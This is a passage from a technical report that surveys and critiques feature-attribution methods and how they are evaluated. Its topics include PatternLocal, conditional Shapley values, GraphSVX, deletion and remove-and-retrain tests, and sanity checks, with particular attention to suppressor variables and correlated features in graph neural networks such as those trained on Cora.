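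The main benchmark, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 artificial images with simple shapes in noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated and creates suppressors. PatternLocal was clearly better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving and rotating shapes in correlated noise, however, two edge-detection filters matched or beat PatternLocal, although they don't use the model.

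The other benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. The result depends on how much of the importance map is counted. The table shows the distance the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest possible distance, and the share of importance that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside lesions, whole map | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
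|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Raw gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

This table does not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods". On the whole map, PatternLocal did worse than both gradient methods. Its highest scores were the closest to the lesions, but 83% of its importance still lay outside them, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose figure varied greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal scored whole patches of the image, which limits how closely it can follow a lesion. Its clearest advantage was over LIME, its starting point.

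PatternLocal fits a linear approximation of the model around one input and shows which features vary with the approximation's output. Like activation patterns, it is meant to give zero to suppressors, even when the model uses them. It needs enough training examples near the input. Each feature must also mean the same thing in every example, as in brain scans that show the head from a standard view. In Cora, the column for "neuron" refers to the same word for every paper, but one paper's third neighbour does not correspond to another's. The PatternLocal paper tested the method only on images, so how well it works on graphs is unknown.

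### Conditional Shapley values

Shapley values describe what each feature adds to a prediction as the features become known one after another. For $M$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. To compute $v(S)$, one needs values for the unknown features. The conditional version, which Chen and colleagues call observational, draws them from the distribution that the known features imply:

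$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\mid x_S=x_S^*\big],$$

where $x^*$ is the actual input. If "monte" is present, "carlo" is then present too.

Take a linear model $f=-2x_1+3x_2$ whose features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, with a linear relation between them. At an input where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Unknown feature follows the known one | Unknown feature at its average |
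|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | −2 + 3 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −2 |
| $x_2$ | 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores in the middle column are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because it adds 0.4 if it comes first and subtracts 0.4 if it comes second, and the Shapley value averages the two. The last column gives −2 and 3, the same as gradient times input. So a conditional Shapley value can be zero for a feature with a large weight, because the feature's direct effect cancels the effect of its dependence on another feature.

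The reverse can also happen. For a paper with both "monte" and "carlo", either word alone reveals the full output, so each gets half the credit in all three models, even if one word has no weight. A suppressor can get a nonzero score even when it is at its average value. In the two-feature model, suppose $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$. Because $x_1$ is high, we would expect some noise in $x_2$. Finding none makes $x_1$ more credible and raises the output, and Wilming and colleagues' formula gives $x_2$ a score of 0.23, whereas gradient times input gives it zero.

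Conditional Shapley values therefore measure how much each feature's value changes the expected output, given how features occur together. Sarpong and Commey recommend them for correlated features, because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations that don't occur in the data. But conditional values also measure something different from interventional ones, so the loan applicant in Chen and colleagues' example would get credit for features that the bank's model ignores.

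The main difficulty is estimating the conditional distributions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes several ways to do it. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives an exact formula for the conditional distributions. Another, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's distribution and uses the normal distribution only for the dependence between features. A third makes no assumption of normality and averages over training examples, giving more weight to those whose known features are similar to the input's. It works well with up to about three known features. With more, too few examples are similar, so Aas and colleagues suggest switching to one of the first two methods.

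They compared these estimates with Kernel SHAP, a common approximation that treats the features as independent. In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all of their methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy as closeness to the true conditional Shapley values, so part of Kernel SHAP's error arises because it estimates a different quantity, the Shapley values computed as if the features were independent.

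The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and Aas and colleagues consider it unmanageable for more than about ten features. Sampling subsets reduces the work but still requires conditional distributions. For Cora's 1,433 words, the normal approximation requires estimating about a million covariances from 2,708 papers. Cora's 0/1 features are also far from normally distributed. In a graph, the words left out of a subset also depend on the words of neighbouring papers. Sarpong and Commey therefore state that the value function for a graph must condition on both the links and the node features.

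Aas and colleagues also propose adding up the scores of dependent features and reporting one score per group. This avoids dividing the credit between "monte" and "carlo".

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate causes from mere correlates. It estimates a causal graph from the data, uses the graph to sample values for unknown features, and multiplies each feature's score by its estimated share of the causal effects on the target, so a feature with no causal path to the target scores zero. This is a problem when features are symptoms. In the glucose example, neither the reading nor the breakfast causes diabetes, so both would score zero, although the reading is the main evidence for the diagnosis.

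### Average values in GraphSVX

GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, applies Shapley values to graphs without estimating conditional distributions. It scores each feature of the node being explained and each other node as a whole. It leaves out a feature by setting it to its average over the dataset, and a node by cutting its links. If this would disconnect a distant node that is still included, GraphSVX restores a shortest path to that node and gives the nodes along the path average features. The scores come from a weighted linear regression on the model's outputs for many such altered graphs.

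Their derivation starts from the conditional expectation and simplifies it twice:

$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)\mid x_S\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E_{\bar S}\big[f(x)\big]\;\approx\; f\big(x_S,\ \text{averages of the others}\big),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the unknown features. The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second that the model is linear. So although the derivation begins with dependence, the method removes it. If "carlo" occurs in 1% of papers, GraphSVX evaluates the network on a paper where "monte" is 1 and "carlo" is 0.01. For the linear model in the last example, it gives −2 and 3.

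The second step can fail even when the features are independent. Suppose a feature $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the output is $\max(0, 2x-1)$. The output equals $x$ in both cases, so its average is 0.5. But at the average value of $x$, which is also 0.5, the output is 0.

GraphSVX measures how the output changes when a feature moves from its average to its actual value, in combination with different sets of other features. To save computation, it skips features whose values lie within a chosen number of standard deviations of the average. In Cora, a word that occurs in 1% of papers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its absence lies only 0.1 standard deviations from the average. Unless the cut-off is smaller than this, absent words get no score, although the network may rely on their absence.

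Even so, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and nodes. Duval and Malliaros therefore vary the features only while all other nodes are disconnected, and vary the nodes only while all features have their actual values. They report that this gave identical explanations in their tests. But the feature scores then describe how the network treats an isolated node. If a word matters only in combination with words in neighbouring papers, its feature score can be zero, and the method credits the neighbours instead.

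Duval and Malliaros also ran a noise test like GraphLIME's. They enlarged the feature tables of Cora and PubMed by 20% with artificial noise features, drawn from the distributions of existing features to look realistic. They then trained new networks and explained 50 predictions. GraphSVX listed almost no noise features, and generally fewer than GraphLIME, GNNExplainer, LIME and SHAP, but this is an easy test even with realistic noise.

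## Testing whether an attribution is right

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that people would not need to estimate which features matter to a network if they already knew. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They remove the highest-scoring features and see how the prediction changes, sometimes after retraining the network. They also build artificial data with known relevant features, or randomise the network's weights and check that the attributions change too. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

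### Removing the top features

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two forms of fidelity test. Deletion fidelity measures how much the output changes when the highlighted parts are removed, and sufficiency checks whether those parts alone preserve the prediction. A good explanation should produce a large change in the deletion test and a small one in the sufficiency test. *GInX-Eval* (2023) notes the common criticism that in both tests, a graph with parts missing may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone.

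The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. In a linear model, setting feature $j$ to zero lowers the output by $w_jx_j$, which is its gradient times input score. Removing features from highest to lowest score lowers the output faster than any other order, so a test that sets removed features to zero favours gradient times input by construction. Replacing feature $j$ with a reference value $r$ instead lowers the output by $w_j(x_j-r)$, which is its Integrated Gradients score with baseline $r$.

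Replacing one feature at a time breaks the correlations between features. Deleting "monte" but not "carlo" creates a paper that never occurs in the data, so the test reproduces the model's arbitrary split of weight between the two words. One could instead draw the replacement value for "monte" from papers that contain "carlo", but that value would always be 1, so the replacement would change nothing. Neither word would get any credit, even in a model that puts all its weight on "monte".

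A link can be removed by deleting it or by setting its message to zero, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a node averages three neighbours, all of which contain "neuron", so the average is 1. Deleting two of the links leaves the average at 1, because the network now divides by one instead of three. Keeping the links but setting their messages to zero reduces the average to 1/3.

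Di Mauro and colleagues compared these two kinds of removal. They used each kind to build a ranking of links with Integrated Gradients, then tested both rankings with both kinds. In nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and network design in the main comparison, each ranking did better when the test removed links the same way its own method did. As a control, they used GIN, which adds up messages without dividing, and there the two kinds of removal gave the same results. A method can therefore score better on a deletion test because it removes links the same way the test does.

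### The July 2026 benchmark

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a benchmark that tests node-feature scores and link scores separately. They used five datasets, including a network of GitHub developers, a network of films, and Cora, each with a node-level and a link-level task. For each of the ten tasks, they explained 100 predictions with eight methods, using both graph convolutional networks and graph attention networks. That makes 16,000 combinations of prediction, network and method, so most of the roughly two million explanations they report must be repeated runs on the same inputs.

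Their main measure, pertinence, compares a method's ranking with random ones. For features, it again swaps in values from a typical node with a different prediction until the prediction changes, for at most 100 steps, and records the output after each one. It then repeats the procedure with 30 to 100 random rankings. With $C(k)$ as the output after $k$ of $K$ steps, the pertinence relative to one random ranking is

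$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[C_{\text{method}}(k)<C_{\text{random}}(k)\big],$$

which is the share of steps at which the method's ranking has lowered the output further. The final score averages this share over the random rankings. For links, the procedure deletes them one by one.

The table gives pertinence for features and then for links. It includes two methods not yet described in this report. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes credit for the output backward through the layers, and GraphMask learns which of a network's messages are unnecessary.

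| Method | Node classification | Node regression | Link classification | Link regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.98 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.68 |
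| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| Raw gradient | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Deconvnet | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.61 / 0.38 |

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients ranked highest on features in every task, with almost identical scores. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default because Integrated Gradients takes about 100 times as long. GNNExplainer was nearly as good on features in node classification but close to random on links.

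The raw gradient probably has low feature scores because it doesn't account for the feature's value. A word that a Cora paper lacks can rank near the top if its slope is steep and positive. The replacement then changes nothing if the replacement paper also lacks the word, and raises the output instead of lowering it if that paper contains the word. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet don't account for the feature's value either, and they have similar scores.

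On links, however, those two methods do well and the raw gradient does not. This is odd because a link in an unweighted graph has a value of 1, so its gradient times input equals its gradient. Widely used software returns the absolute value of the raw gradient, which would hide whether a link raises or lowers the output. If the benchmark did this, its figures for the raw gradient partly reflect the missing sign.

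Pertinence measures how often a ranking beats a random one, but not by how much. It also counts ties as failures, so a random ranking can score below 0.5. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they recommend rejecting any explanation that scores below 0.5. The replacement values come from a real node, but halfway through the procedure the input is a mixture of two nodes, which may contain the word "monte" without "carlo".

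The guidelines also call stability scores of at least 0.95 suitable for regulatory reporting. But these scores only compare repeated runs on the same input, so even a map that doesn't depend on the network could score 1.00.

None of the eight methods was designed to account for feature dependence. Nerini and colleagues excluded GraphLIME because they required every method to score both features and links and to handle all four kinds of task. They kept networks that predict poorly, including one that explained only 31% of the variance in a link regression task, because their measures concern the network's behaviour rather than the real target. High pertinence for such a network is therefore weak evidence about the data.

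### Deleting a suppressor

In the two-feature model of Wilming and colleagues, $x_1$ contains the target plus noise, and $x_2$ contains only correlated noise. They derived what happens to the average squared error when someone sets one feature to zero in the best classifier. Let $w$ be the weight of $x_1$. The error rises by

$$w^2c^2s_1^2 \ \text{ for } x_2, \qquad 2w-w^2+w^2s_1^2(2c^2-1)\ \text{ for } x_1.$$

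With $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$, $w$ is 0.70 and the error with both features is 0.23. Deleting the suppressor raises the error by 0.25, because the noise that $x_2$ cancelled stays in the output. Deleting the informative feature raises it by 1.02, to 1.25. Always predicting zero would give a lower error of 1, because the suppressor by itself adds only noise.

Other replacement values change the size of these effects. Wilming and colleagues also derived the result of shuffling a feature's values among the examples. The last row of the table follows from the same model if each removed feature takes its expected value given the other one:

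| Replacement | Rise in error for the suppressor | Rise in error for the informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Shuffled values | 0.51 | 1.91 |
| Expected value given the other feature | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Shuffling has a larger effect because the shuffled feature adds unrelated noise. The expected values account for the correlation, but the suppressor still gets credit because its actual value contains information about the noise that $x_1$ alone doesn't provide.

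Deletion measures how much the model's performance depends on a feature, and this model does depend on $x_2$, so deletion can't establish whether a suppressor should get a score. Anyone who wants scores only for features related to the target would count the 0.25 as an error of the test. Wilming and colleagues suggest treating such tests as attribution methods, with the same weakness as the methods they are supposed to evaluate.

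### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They replace the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average value, then train new networks on the altered images. They treat a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better attribution method.

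An experiment with random removal shows why retraining matters. Replacing a random 90% of each image cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.7% to 0.5%, but newly trained networks reached 63.5% on the altered images. Most of the drop came from showing the old network images unlike its training data. In the full test, the raw gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient, although a variant that squares the gradients before averaging did much better than random.

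Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that deletion evaluates a particular model, while ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. This difference matters when features are redundant. If a model puts all its weight on "monte", a map that correctly gives "monte" all the credit would fail ROAR, because the retrained network could use "carlo" instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they remove different shares of the input and look for a sudden drop.

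Retraining does not reliably settle whether suppressors deserve credit either, because it credits a suppressor only if the remaining features cannot replace it. In the two-feature model, a classifier retrained on $x_1$ alone is right 87% of the time, no better than the original classifier after the suppressor $x_2$ is deleted, so $x_2$ gets credit with or without retraining. In Hooker and colleagues' own artificial data, suppressors get credit only without retraining. All 16 features share the same strong noise, but only four also contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues describe the other 12 as uninformative, but they are suppressors, since a linear model can use them to cancel the noise. Deleting them without retraining quickly lowers accuracy. With retraining, accuracy holds until the informative features start to be deleted, because a new model can use those four to cancel the noise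 among themselves.

The pattern of removal can also reveal the correct class. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of missing pixels as cues. Suppose a method removes "neuron" from every Cora paper on neural networks but leaves it in the others. The retrained model can then learn that any paper containing the word is about something else.

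Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution map can do better on ROAR after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label equals the first. If some maps rank the first flip higher and others the second, removing the top-ranked flip deletes the information about the label only some of the time. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first flip higher, removal deletes that information every time, even though the new map doesn't depend on the model.

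They found a similar effect in photographs. Blurring the attribution maps adds no information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, seemingly because the pixels are then removed in contiguous blocks. On a set of bird photographs, retraining after removing a random half of the pixels gave 71% accuracy, while removing one random block of the same size gave 28%. Adjacent pixels are largely redundant, so when the removed pixels are scattered, those that remain probably hold enough of the same information. In a graph with strong homophily, a method that removes a word from a whole neighbourhood at once might gain a similar advantage.

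Most retraining tests for graphs evaluate attributions to links. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, train one network on the links an attribution method ranks as most important and another on those it ranks as least important, then test both on intact graphs. If a network does well, they conclude that its links were enough to predict the class, but they draw no conclusion from poor performance because training can fail for other reasons. GNNExplainer's rankings did about as well as random ones in most of their experiments. The order of the other methods changed with the dataset, the network design and the share of links kept, so they advise against using retraining as a general benchmark.

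Node features can distort these results. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in two classes, a network trained on graphs with very few bonds still reached 65% accuracy, because atoms without bonds kept their features. When Rezaei and colleagues removed those atoms, accuracy fell to 17%. This is far below chance, so a lack of information in the remaining bonds can't fully explain it.

### Comparing with a known answer

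Even with artificial data, where the researcher decides which features matter, there can be two correct answers. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish the features that influence the model from those related to the target. In their two-feature example, both features influence the model, but only $x_1$ is related to the target. They scored methods against the features related to the target.

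Wilming and colleagues' benchmark, which first appeared in 2021, uses images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class affects pixels in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affects the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right pixels are therefore suppressors, which a linear classifier can use to remove the disturbance from the upper-left pixels. All pixels also contain correlated noise. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and measured how well each method separated class-related pixels from the rest.

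At the highest signal strength, activation patterns and three related methods had AUCs close to 1. LIME and two methods based on shuffling features stayed around 0.6. Shapley values were in between, even with an option that accounts for correlations. The shuffling methods gave more importance to the upper-right corner than to the lower-left one, which contains the signal without the disturbance.

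These results show that many methods highlight features unrelated to the target. They are weaker evidence that activation patterns explain models better, because with enough data an activation pattern recovers the signal pattern that defines the correct answer. The best-performing methods also produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images. If the correct answer were instead defined as the set of features that influence the model, a score for the upper-right corner would be correct.

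Tests that plant structures in graphs have a weakness, since a network may not use everything the researcher planted. In the artificial dataset BA-2Motifs, each graph contains either a ring of five nodes or a house-shaped group of nodes. A network can classify every graph by looking only for houses. An explanation that highlights nothing in the ring would then describe the network correctly, but the test would mark it wrong. Rezaei and colleagues added a third class with triangles, so that recognising one shape is no longer enough to classify every graph.

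A test is easier to interpret when the network can succeed only by using a particular feature. Sahoo and Mishra came close to this when they planted a strong artificial feature to test GRAFT. The power-grid study instead used a shuffled dummy feature to check whether useless features score near zero. Neither feature was a suppressor or had a redundant copy, so neither test covers feature dependence.

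### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic requirement, that a map explaining a network should change when the network changes. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising them.

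The raw gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomised. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once, but the outline of the object stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input.

For Cora, the same effect would make a rank correlation of absolute scores misleading, because absent words score zero whatever the network's weights are.

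Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and similar maps are then weak evidence about the method. They designed other tasks, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a digit is missing, or classifying a pair of photographs in which only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, like the raw gradient, produced different maps for trained and random networks.

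Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it responds enough on ordinary photographs. This weakens the case for rejecting it on this test alone. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It is certainly too weak to detect problems with feature dependence, because a linear model's gradient equals its weights and so passes easily, even when a suppressor has the largest weight.

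### Auditing a model or studying its subject

The tests disagree in a predictable way when features are dependent. The table shows which features get credit in the two-feature suppressor model and in the model that gives "monte" a weight of 2 and "carlo" a weight of 0, assuming that both words are related to the subject:

| Test | Suppressor | "Monte", which the model uses | "Carlo", which it ignores |
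|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one feature, keep the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete one feature and retrain | Yes | No | No |
| Check for association with the target | No | Yes | Yes |

An auditor wants to know what a particular trained model responds to, so the first row applies. For a rejected loan applicant, useful replacement values are ones the applicant could have, such as a higher income, rather than zero or the average. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting which parts of the input the test removes at each step, how it removes them, and which output it measures. Auditors should also delete correlated features together, so that the altered input still resembles real data. Tests with planted features or random weights are useful preliminary checks on the attribution method.

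The best starting point for testing a claim about the world is the association between the feature and the target in the data, which can be measured without a model. Retraining with and without the feature then shows whether it adds information that the others lack. If a feature is unrelated to the target on its own but retraining without it lowers accuracy, it is probably a suppressor or part of an interaction. If it is related to the target but retraining without it doesn't lower accuracy, other features carry the same information.

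A standard significance test will report too many associations in a graph because it treats the nodes as independent. In Cora, linked papers tend to share both words and subjects, so its 2,708 papers provide less evidence than 2,708 independent ones would. A causal claim also requires either an experiment or well-supported assumptions about how the features arise. For example, a blood glucose reading is strongly associated with diabetes and passes every test in the table, but it is a result of the disease, not its cause.
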